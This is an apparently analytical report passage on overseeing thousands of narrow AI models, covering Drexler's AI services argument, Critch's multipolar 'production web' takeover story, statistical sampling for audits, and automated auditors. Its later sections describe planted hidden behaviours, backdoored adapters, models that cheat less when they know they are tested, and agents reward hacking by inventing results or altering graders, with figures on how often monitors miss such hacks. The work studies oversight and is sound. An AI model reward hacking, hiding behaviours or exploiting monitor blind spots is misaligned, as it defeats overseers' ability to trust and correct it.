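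The experiments fit this fairly well. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams beat independent teams by about 9 points but only matched single agents. A strong supervisor couldn't make up for weak workers. Teams with GPT-5 supervising GPT-5 nano agents solved 19 percent of web research tasks, compared with 34 percent when every agent was GPT-5. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak supervisor did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one.

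Supervision can be a serious weakness when the messages between agents contain errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study that introduced faults into these messages. Flat teams kept 53 percent task success, because the evidence could reach the final answer by another path. Chains and hierarchies kept about 3 percent, because the evidence had only one path. Across the study's 29,000 runs, 21 percent of failures gave no immediate sign of a problem.

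Letting agents criticise one another isn't a dependable way to catch errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which peer criticism eliminated a correct minority view. In another case, agents working in sequence settled on a confident forecast without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance. A reviewer who read only the final forecast would have had no reason to doubt it.

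## Whether many narrow systems are easier to oversee than one general system

Splitting one job among several agents can make mistakes harder to trace. Giving separate jobs to separate systems might make them easier to trace, since a reviewer can examine a system that sorts refund requests without understanding everything else a firm does. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases a general account of AI on a similar idea. Drexler expected a growing collection of services, each using limited time and resources to perform a bounded task for a client, whereas studies of advanced AI had typically assumed a single agent that pursued goals in the world and improved itself.

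One of those services would build new services. Its duties would include interpreting requests, asking for clarification, developing and testing systems, and monitoring and upgrading them. This is close to what a model-building pipeline does.

Applied to such a pipeline, the hopeful argument has four premises:

1. A narrow task has a clear test, so people can judge each product on its own.
2. A bounded system can do only limited harm.
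3. Separate systems do not pursue a common aim.
4. People can stay in charge of development without slowing it down.

If all four are true, overseeing 10,000 models takes a long time, but each part of the work is easy. Drexler was more cautious, warning that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and that some services would "please the people they harm".

### Whether a narrow task has a clear test

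Drexler argues that developers can describe a bounded task by its purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects, without needing a formal definition. For example, developers didn't need to define translation precisely to build a translation system, because the training data, objective and resource limits specified the task well enough.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that complex work can be divided neatly among separate services. While writing his response, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. This creates a dilemma because powerful services are harder to make safe, while weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single general agent.

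Much of the back-office firm's catalogue avoids this dilemma, because sorting refund emails takes far less understanding than criticising a theory. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, dividing the work among agents also worked well for financial analysis, but not for planning in Minecraft. So the premise is plausible for part of the catalogue, as long as the clear test measures the right thing, unlike the hospital algorithm's cost target.

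### Narrow training and narrow ability

Drexler's case for limited harm rests partly on a comparison with engineered products such as race cars, which can't carry a busload of passengers. Unneeded abilities take resources to build and run, so a process that takes those resources into account will leave them out. He expected abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent".

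This reasoning applies to a model built from scratch for one task. However, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers typically make domain-specific models by fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's abilities, and the pipeline would have to do extra work to remove them. Training on a narrow set of examples therefore doesn't necessarily produce a model with narrow abilities.

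In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal or medical material mixed with general examples, then compared each model with its original version on 28 benchmarks to measure how much general ability remained. These are some of the results for a Qwen model with 80 billion weights after legal training.

| What the test measured | Relative change |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +0.4% |
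| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.7% |
| Length of answers | −4.3% |
| Performance across languages | −16.4% |

The legal specialist kept its general knowledge. Other models lost more, and how much they lost depended on the training method. Training on example answers lowered scores by an average of 12.7 percent, while training the models to prefer better answers over worse ones lowered them by 2.7 percent in a matched comparison. These averages also reflect style, such as length, so they don't measure ability alone. But even after the larger loss, a model can still do most of what the original could.

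Preference training largely preserved the Llama models' knowledge but reduced their refusal of unsafe requests by 7.1 percent. Smaller LoRA adapters preserved more of the original behaviour, but the models learned less about law. The small adapters that make it possible to mass-produce specialist models may therefore produce some of the least narrow ones.

An average can also conceal what a model has lost. Suppose a base model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and its specialised version answers 75. The specialist may have lost 15 answers and gained 10. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count losses and gains separately, then subtract the share of losses that guessing would explain:

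F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

Here a is the share of correct answers and k is the number of options. In the example, this gives 0.20/3 × 0.25, or about 1.7 percent, so roughly 13 of the 15 losses are real. When Harmon and colleagues applied the method to coding and mathematics specialists made from general Qwen models, they found low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models. Some of the knowledge that seemed missing was only harder to extract. For example, a coding model asked about a US president might put the answer inside computer code. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a wrong answer that the ability is gone.

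A firm could try to build narrow models from scratch, but some narrow skills are hard to learn without training on other skills too. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether the number of ones among 16 chosen binary digits was odd or even. When the training data also included four easier puzzles, each about four of those digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard puzzle learned it. The researchers call the task fairly contrived, and note that some narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need training on a broad collection of text.

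The researchers also tried to narrow trained networks by removing the neurons that mattered least for one puzzle. A little more training often restored some skill at another puzzle. Removing neurons worked better when extra training had first pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. Builders can therefore narrow a model's abilities, but a pipeline that scores models only on their task gives no credit for doing so.

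The better argument for the premise is that overseers can limit what a model can do with its abilities. Drexler recommends controls on a system's inputs, resources and connections, which work even if nobody understands its weights. Restricting the refund sorter to three labels is one such control. Agents with tools are harder to contain, though narrow tasks still help an overseer recognise unusual behaviour. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help making neurotoxins would stand out.

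### Harm without a common aim

Drexler argues that a collection of services need not behave like one large agent. Its members can compete or criticise one another, and there is no standard way to combine their goals into one. Collusion is harder when the systems are numerous and varied and make one-off decisions that the others mostly can't see.

The firm has 10,000 models, and most never interact, so they are unlikely to collude. But models in the same family are very similar, and the Gradient Institute warns that when similar agents fail together, the result can look like genuine agreement. Drexler's proposal to have services check one another therefore needs checkers from different families.

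Another problem, which Ngo raises, is that something has to combine the services. A system that could assign them to any task would need broad knowledge and might have to carry out long plans. If it had its own goals, it could use the services to pursue them. A pipeline that sets 10,000 objectives already does part of this job, so many narrow products can still depend on one broad system.

Drexler answers that designing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Ngo expected him to say that the coordinator could also consist of bounded services. Their disagreement would then be about whether such an arrangement could compete with a unified one. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* observes that systems with many components have become dominant and coordinating them has become central. This supports his forecast, but it also makes Ngo's question about the coordinator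 more pressing.

Many systems can also cause harm together without any coordinator or common aim. Andrew Critch illustrates this with a story about a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage their staff, because companies that don't fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another and eventually need nothing from companies outside the web.

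Each company roughly maximises production in its own sector. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming consumers. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people can no longer survive.

Critch retells the story with engineering automated before management, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of losing their role to digital currencies. Each version ends the same way because competition drives it. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

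The production web is a story, so it can't show how likely such an outcome is. It also mixes two kinds of failure, wrong goals in individual systems and competitive pressure between companies. The companies' true objectives came from training and are opaque, which suggests that some of the systems have the wrong goals even on their own. A system that really served its owners could warn them and help them negotiate with rivals. But the warning would help only if the owners could agree to slow down together, since a company that slowed down alone would lose business. Critch therefore recommends both giving individual systems better goals and reducing the competitive pressure on them.

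Drexler expected perverse interactions among services to be routine and thought researchers would learn from them. That hope is reasonable if someone watches the services interact, but a reviewer who sees only each product's test score can't learn from those interactions.

### Whether people can stay in charge

Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement. Participation means doing some of the work, which may cause delays. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for problems and intervening. He argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow the development loop, because people can do both from outside it.

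Drexler's argument concerns basic research, such as work on better training methods. He explicitly excludes applications that affect the world, many of which he expects to need extensive human involvement. A pipeline's products are applications, so the premise that people can stay in charge of them without losing speed goes further than his argument. He does partly defend the premise, arguing that guidance is part of making a useful product and shouldn't count as a delay.

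Ngo expects competition to push people out anyway. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive. Drexler argues that strategic decisions differ from split-second ones because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. This is more convincing for a company's overall strategy than for thousands of small product launches. People can guide the firm's 50 families with little delay, but they can't take part in building all 10,000 products without slowing the pipeline considerably.

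### Ten thousand passes and a growing queue

Suppose all 10,000 models pass their tests with perfect scores. Each client has 50 of them, and each model handles 1,000 cases a month. Each model correctly refers the hardest 6 percent of its cases, or 60 a month, to the client's staff. The staff therefore receive 3,000 referrals a month but can deal with only 1,000.

The first 16 models that a client installs refer 960 cases a month to staff, and customers get prompt answers. The 17th raises the total to 1,020, slightly more than the 1,000 that staff can handle. With all 50 running, staff receive 3,000 cases a month and the queue grows by 2,000. After six months it holds 12,000 cases, and a newly referred customer must wait a year. The people with the hardest problems get the worst service, an outcome the firm would never have approved.

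The false premise is that people can judge each product on its own. The tests were clear and every model passed, but whether one model's 60 referrals a month are acceptable depends on how many the other 49 make. Each model adds only a little work, and the 17th is no worse than the first. No model has the goal of creating a queue, so a search for collusion would find nothing. People could stop the rollout at any time if they knew about the problem.

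Waiting time depends on all 50 models together, so tests of individual models could not have measured it. Penalising referrals in every model would shorten the queue but serve customers worse. To bring total referrals down to 1,000, each model would have to refer 20 cases instead of 60, leaving software to decide two-thirds of the hard ones. Reserving staff time for the tasks where mistakes do the most damage would make more sense, but somebody would have to compare the tasks.

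One general system with the same 50 instructions would create the same queue, but its log would contain all the referrals, and the client could set a single monthly limit for the system. The system would also have access to refunds, invoices and phone calls at once, so a defect could do more damage than one in a refund sorter. The firm could keep its narrow models and still detect the queue by adding up referrals for each client, which would mean checking 200 totals a month. This works only if somebody realises beforehand that the models send referrals to the same staff.

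## How many products must be checked

The back-office firm can cheaply add up the referrals for 200 clients, but having an engineer review all 10,000 models at $75 each would cost $750,000, so it has to review a sample and infer the condition of the rest. The sample size it needs depends mostly on whether defects are scattered across the models or concentrated in groups of related ones.

### Scattered defects and the rule of three

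Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 models are defective, in no particular pattern, and that testing a defective model always exposes it. If the firm tests n models at random, the chance that it misses all ten is about

(1 − n/10,000)¹⁰

The firm would need about 2,600 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Those tests would cost $195,000 and find 2.6 of the ten on average. The other seven or so would stay in use unless the ones the firm found led it to a common cause.

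In a very large catalogue where a share p of the products is defective, the chance that n tests find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A defect rate of 1 percent calls for about 300 tests, and a rate of 0.1 percent for about 3,000. The firm gets by with 2,600 only because that is already a quarter of its catalogue. With a million models and the same defect rate, it would need about 3,000.

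Doctors use the rule in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons who had seen no case of a complication in n operations to take 3/n as the upper 95 percent limit on its risk. By the same rule, a firm that tests 300 models and finds nothing wrong can conclude only that the defect rate is probably below 1 percent, which could still mean 100 defective models in a pool of 10,000.

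### One model from each family

If a bad teacher passes a defect to all 200 of its students, and the test reveals that defect, testing one model from each of the 50 families is enough to find it. The firm must choose the models by family, because a random draw of 50 from the whole catalogue would miss a given bad family 36 percent of the time. It therefore needs a register of which family each model belongs to.

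Testing one model per family is unreliable when only some students inherit the defect. If half of them do, the firm must test five models from a family for a 95 percent chance of finding a defective one. If a tenth do, it must test 27. A family sample also gives little information about scattered defects. A mixed plan covers both inherited and scattered defects by testing the same number of randomly chosen models in every family.

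| Models tested per family | Total tests | Cost | Chance of detecting a bad family if all students inherit | If a tenth inherit | Chance of meeting one of 10 scattered defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $3,750 | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| 6 | 300 | $22,500 | 100% | 47% | 26% |
| 27 | 1,350 | $101,250 | 100% | 95% | 77% |
| 52 | 2,600 | $195,000 | 100% | 99.8% | 95% |

The last plan requires the same number of checks as the purely random sample, 2,600, so a firm already doing that many can cover the families with no extra checks. Most firms would probably settle for something closer to the second row, which would catch every fully inherited defect but miss most scattered ones.

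A model also belongs to more than one family. The refund sorters may share a template with one another and a base model with the invoice checkers, so the sample should include at least one model for every template, teacher and base model in use.

### Accepting a batch, and deciding what deserves more effort

Manufacturers faced this problem long before software firms did. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used the methods of Harold Dodge and Harry Romig on bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship. An inspector tests n items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most c of them are defective. The aim is to decide whether to accept the batch, and the method isn't meant to estimate its quality. If a share p of a large batch is defective, the chance of acceptance is

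P(accept) = Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the firm tests 100 models and allows one defect. A batch with 0.35 percent defective then passes about 95 percent of the time, and one with 4 percent defective passes about 9 percent of the time. This roughly matches the customary targets in the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, which are a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good batch and a 10 percent risk of accepting a bad one. Allowing no defects at all sounds safer, but it would reject the better batch 30 percent of the time.

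A factory that rejects a batch of bullets can scrap it and make another. But if the firm rebuilds a rejected family with the same teacher and template, it will probably get the same defect again, so it has to find the cause first.

Dodge also thought that inspectors should put more effort into the characteristics that matter most. The US Department of Defense (1996) built this into *MIL-STD-1916*, its standard for accepting goods from contractors, which sets the amount of checking by a characteristic's importance to the user. The back-office firm could sort its families into three risk tiers:

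- 30 families whose output staff read before acting on it, such as call summaries, with one test each
- 15 families whose output moves money without anyone reading it, with 27 tests each
- 5 families of agents that can pay, delete or send things, with a test of all 200 members

That makes 1,435 tests, costing $107,625. The firm would miss most scattered defects among the call summarisers, which it may be able to accept. The bigger weakness is that a product's tier depends on how its output is used. A client might start feeding call summaries to a payment agent, and the summariser would stay in the lowest tier unless somebody moved it.

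### Pipelines that never stop

A pipeline that releases models every day has no finished batch to accept or reject. Dodge designed a plan for such cases, called CSP-1, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out in three steps:

1. Check every item until i in a row are sound.
2. From then on, check only a fraction f.
3. On finding a defect, go back to checking every item.

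If defects occur at a steady rate p, the long-run share of items checked is f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]. The table shows this share when i is 100 and f is 5 percent.

| True defect rate | Share of models checked | Defective models released, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

Checking increases as quality falls, and on average no more than about 1.5 percent of the output goes out defective, whatever the defect rate. That limit assumes a stable process. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan guarantees a different limit without that assumption.

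For a pipeline the difference is large, because its defects can start all at once. Suppose a firm checks every model until 100 in a row are sound, then checks only one in 20. Just after it makes that switch, someone edits a template and every later model comes out defective. On average, 19 defective models go out before a check catches one. If this happened after every switch, about 16 percent of the output would be defective. The firm can avoid releasing most of these defective models by returning to full checking whenever anyone changes a template, teacher or base model.

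The plan also needs a rule for when to stop production, or a bad pipeline could keep its checkers busy indefinitely. *MIL-STD-1916* lets the government stop accepting a product after long periods of full checking, until the contractor has removed the causes of the defects. Sampling then restarts at a stricter level. After even one critical defect, the contractor must hold back the affected units, notify the government, find and correct the cause, and check every available unit. For the back-office firm, one agent that deleted a client's records would be reason enough to stop releasing the whole family of agents it belongs to.

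### Failures too rare to see in a test

Testing a model may still miss a failure that occurs on very few inputs. The rule of three applies here too, with inputs in place of models. If a refund sorter makes a disastrous mistake on one email in 100,000, the firm needs about 300,000 test emails for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Yet 200 such sorters, each handling 1,000 emails a month, would make the mistake about 24 times a year. Putting these models in the top risk tier wouldn't help much if the firm still tested each one on 500 emails.

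In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. This let them forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

Another approach is to make the failure more common, measure how often it occurs, and work backward to estimate the original rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned model, so they couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took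 a few hundred thousand attempts to find out by direct testing.

Their method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each next token, then keeps going past the base model:

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) + a normalising term

An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and higher values give artificial models that fail more often. At an α of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed, or 12 percent. The researchers use the token probabilities in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extend that trend back to −1. If the rate fell fivefold each time α dropped by 1, for example, the fine-tuned model would fail about once in 58,000 attempts.

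Even with the trend extended that far, 37 of the 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. The firm could use the method because it holds both sets of weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that devotes more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and uses no artificial models. Both methods need somebody to define the failure first, so neither can estimate the rate of a failure nobody has thought of.

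### Why most alarms are false

Machine auditors are cheap enough to run on every model. Suppose one catches 90 percent of defective models and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound ones. In a catalogue of 10,000 models, 10 of them defective, it flags 9 of the defective models and about 100 of the sound ones. Only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. The auditor is accurate by most standards, but most of its flags are wrong because sound models outnumber defective ones by 999 to 1.

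A second review makes the list of flagged models much more useful. Suppose an engineer examines every model on it and confirms 90 percent of the real defects and 5 percent of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real defects | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine auditor on 10,000 models | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Engineer on 109 flagged models | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |

The engineer's review costs $8,175 and misses about one more real defect, so the two stages together miss 1.9 of the ten. A second machine auditor with the same error rates would leave only one false alarm if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but 50 if it repeated half of them. No second stage can catch a defective model that the first one passed.

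Sorting the flags by family helps and requires no extra testing. A sound family of 200 students should produce about two flags, both false alarms, whereas a family in which a tenth of the students are defective should produce about 20. The firm should review a family with that many flags first. However, similar models can set off the same false alarm, so a cluster of flags doesn't prove that the family is bad.

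OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents in stages. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the stages are, in order, probes of a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The company also audits current traffic to evaluate the system.

### Whether testing everything by machine makes sampling unnecessary

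If a machine can test all 10,000 models, the firm has little need for a sample to find scattered defects. The two-stage review finds about eight of the ten for $8,175 plus computing costs, while the random sample of 2,600 finds fewer than three for $195,000. But this comparison assumes the auditor's error rates are known, and the firm can learn them only by having people check some of the same models.

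The errors also distort any count of defects. The auditor flags 1.09 percent of the catalogue, about 11 times the true defect rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which for defects is

true rate = (share flagged − α) / (s − α)

where s is the share of defective models that the auditor catches and α is the share of sound models that it flags. With the firm's figures, this gives (0.0109 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1 percent, which is correct. But if people had measured α as 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the same formula would give 21 defective models instead of 10. To measure α to within a tenth of a point, the firm would have to check about 7,900 of its sound models by hand, after which it would hardly need the machine.

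Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when a machine judge saves human labour. They divided the number of human checks that direct sampling needs by the number needed to calibrate a judge to the same precision:

η = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

Here θ is the true defect rate, and the judge saves labour only if the ratio η is above 1. When language models judged one another's answers to a broad set of exam questions, η exceeded 1 in 6 of 56 pairings, and the highest value was 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84 percent of the time, yet its ratio was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many human checks as not using it at all. More machine judgements can't fix this, because the uncertainty comes from the human-checked sample. For an auditor with the firm's error rates and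 a large catalogue, the formula gives a ratio of 0.08.

Prediction-powered inference uses the machine more cautiously. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few human labels with many machine labels and still get valid margins of error, without assuming anything about the machine's accuracy. In its later, adjustable form, the estimate is

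λ × (machine average on unchecked items) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on checked items

Suppose a machine judge finds that a refund sorter got 92 percent of 50,000 emails right. People check a random sample of 400 other emails and find 88 percent right, while the machine judge finds 91 percent right in the same sample. If λ, the weight given to the machine's judgments, is 1, the estimate is 92 + (88 − 91), or 89 percent; if λ is 0, the firm ignores the machine and reports 88 percent. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ from the data so that the estimate is essentially never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

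*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) showed that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and machine scores. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels, which could help considerably when the firm measures ordinary accuracy. For the rare defects in the running example, the correlation between flags and defects is only 0.27, so the saving is about 7 percent. The auditor is useful for finding these defects but does little to reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate how many there are.

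The human-checked models must also be a representative sample of the catalogue. If the firm used only its 109 flagged models, 8 percent of the sample would be defective, compared with 0.1 percent of the catalogue. Lee and colleagues found that prediction-powered estimates can be inaccurate with such a mismatch. Their own correction still works, provided the auditor's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these rates may differ between models. For example, an auditor might wrongly flag 1 percent of refund sorters and 5 percent of call summarisers, so a firm that compares model families needs human checks in each.

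People can choose some models with higher probability than others, as long as the calculation corrects for the unequal probabilities. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses the machine's predictions to decide which items people should label. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, which was often badly wrong but still useful for this purpose. With 200 human labels, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 when every group got the same number of labels.

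For critical characteristics, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* normally requires contractors to use automated screening or a fail-safe manufacturing process, and then to sample the output to verify that the screening works. The back-office firm could do the same by having an engineer review all 109 flagged models and six unflagged ones from each family, for about $30,700. If all 300 unflagged models in the sample proved sound, the auditor could still have missed up to about 100 scattered defects. But if the auditor had passed an entire family with a defect that an engineer would recognise, the sample would expose the mistake.

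## Automated auditors and how far to trust them

The back-office firm's plan for checking 10,000 models assumed an automated auditor that catches 90 percent of defective models and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound ones. Real auditors catch far fewer on the hardest public tests, and several of those tests don't measure false alarms. What an auditor catches depends heavily on what it examines. It can talk to the finished model, read the log of the run that built it, or compare its weights with the base model's. The log may reveal that an agent trained on the test questions, which a conversation probably wouldn't. A habit that a student model picked up from its teacher might leave nothing suspicious in the log but still show up in conversation or in the weights.

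### Auditors that converse with the product

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher gives it a seed instruction, which is a short description of a test situation, such as a customer pressing an agent to pay a claim that the policy excludes. An automated auditor expands the seed into a conversation of several turns with the agent, writing the customer's messages and simulating any tools. Petri then scores and summarises the tested agent's behaviour. Testing one idea this way takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on work.

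Bloom, another Anthropic tool, measures a single behaviour in more depth. The researcher names the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to test for it, then reports how often it occurs and how severe it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found in *Bloom* that the tool's results correlated strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones trained to misbehave. The firm could use Bloom to measure how often its refund agents fail to send hard cases to staff, but somebody would have to think of that failure first.

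Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise as tests. Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that researchers can now adjust the auditor and the target separately, and that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has also built Bloom into Petri and written an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. That realism matters if other models behave like Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated much less when its prompt said it was taking a benchmark.

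Auditing through conversation works better on the firm's agents than on its small models. The refund sorter can output only three labels, so all an auditor can do is send it emails and look at the labels.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well automated auditors find planted defects. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it.

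An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
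| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A control that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Batches of answers that the model must finish | 51.6% |
| Batches in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain text that the model must continue | 58.0% |

A helper model prepared the batches in the last three rows. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

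Petri's summaries lowered the agent's average success rate but helped it identify some behaviours. With them, the agent identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version with its default seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage, so the result is weak evidence of how Petri 3.0 would perform with seeds written for refunds.

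A success rate of 58 percent is also less useful to the firm than it sounds, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. On a product with no such behaviour, all ten would be wrong. Running the agent once on each of the firm's 10,000 products would produce 100,000 guesses to sort through.

The runs themselves are cheap. Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 at $5 per million output tokens, so 25,000 tokens cost about 13 cents, or $1,250 for the whole catalogue. The total could easily be several times higher, because this estimate leaves out the text the agent reads and the cost of running the products.

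### Auditors that read the log

Li and colleagues, who tested how much direction an agent needs to design a benchmark, also built HackBench, a test for auditors that read logs. It contains 169 logs of agents working on 13 long machine-learning research tasks. Each log includes the task, the agent's reasoning, its numbered commands and the computer's responses. A language model acting as a monitor reads the whole log and returns the numbers of the commands it judges to be reward hacking.

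The offending commands are hard to find. The median log has 264 commands and over a million characters, but only one of its commands is a hack. Some logs contain many more hacks, up to 383. The hacks fall into eight types, including inventing results, altering the grader, training on held-out data and reporting only favourable outcomes. A monitor can't find them by searching for suspicious words, because the same command may be legitimate in one task and a hack in another.

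Li and colleagues score the monitors with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really are hacks, and recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a log contains one hack and a monitor flags it along with two innocent commands, the monitor's precision is 33 percent, its recall is 100 percent and its F1 is 50 percent. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 67 percent, but F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a monitor can't get a high score by flagging almost everything.

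| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.66 | 54.10 | 56.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.47 | 54.59 | 58.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.90 | 57.87 | 55.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.03 | 38.39 | 44.71 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

These figures are averages over the 169 logs, so Claude Opus 5's F1 of 64.88 is lower than the 71.1 given by calculating F1 from its average precision and recall. On average, it missed 27 percent of the offending commands in a log. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better.

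Only 41 of the logs contain hacks that agents committed on their own. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and their own hacks were of only a few types, so Li and colleagues planted hacks in the other 128. GLM-5.2 inserted the commands into honest logs and changed the computer's later responses to match. Planting hacks provides a known answer for each log, but a planted command may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent chose itself, and the overall score combines both kinds.

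Every log in the test contains a hack, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on honest runs. The precision column counts only the innocent commands that a monitor flagged in dishonest logs. A monitor that flagged something in every run would not lose precision for flagging honest ones, but in a catalogue where most runs are honest, its false alarms would make the real cases hard to find.

Reading a log costs more than a short conversation. The average HackBench log has about 1.12 million characters, or roughly 280,000 tokens at four characters each. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading one log costs $1.40 and reading 10,000 costs $14,000. Training a refund sorter probably produces a much shorter log than a research project, so the firm might pay far less.

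PostTrainBench used a similar judge to penalise agents that broke its rules. But a log auditor can detect only what leaves evidence in the log, and Dang and colleagues' destructive teacher left almost none that their auditor could find.

### Auditors that examine weights

Computing a few statistics from adapters' weights is the least compute-intensive way to screen thousands of them. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) uses this method to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on. It reduces each adapter to 20 numbers and trains a simple classifier to tell poisoned adapters from harmless ones. The classifier labelled every unseen test adapter correctly in three model families, without running any of the models.

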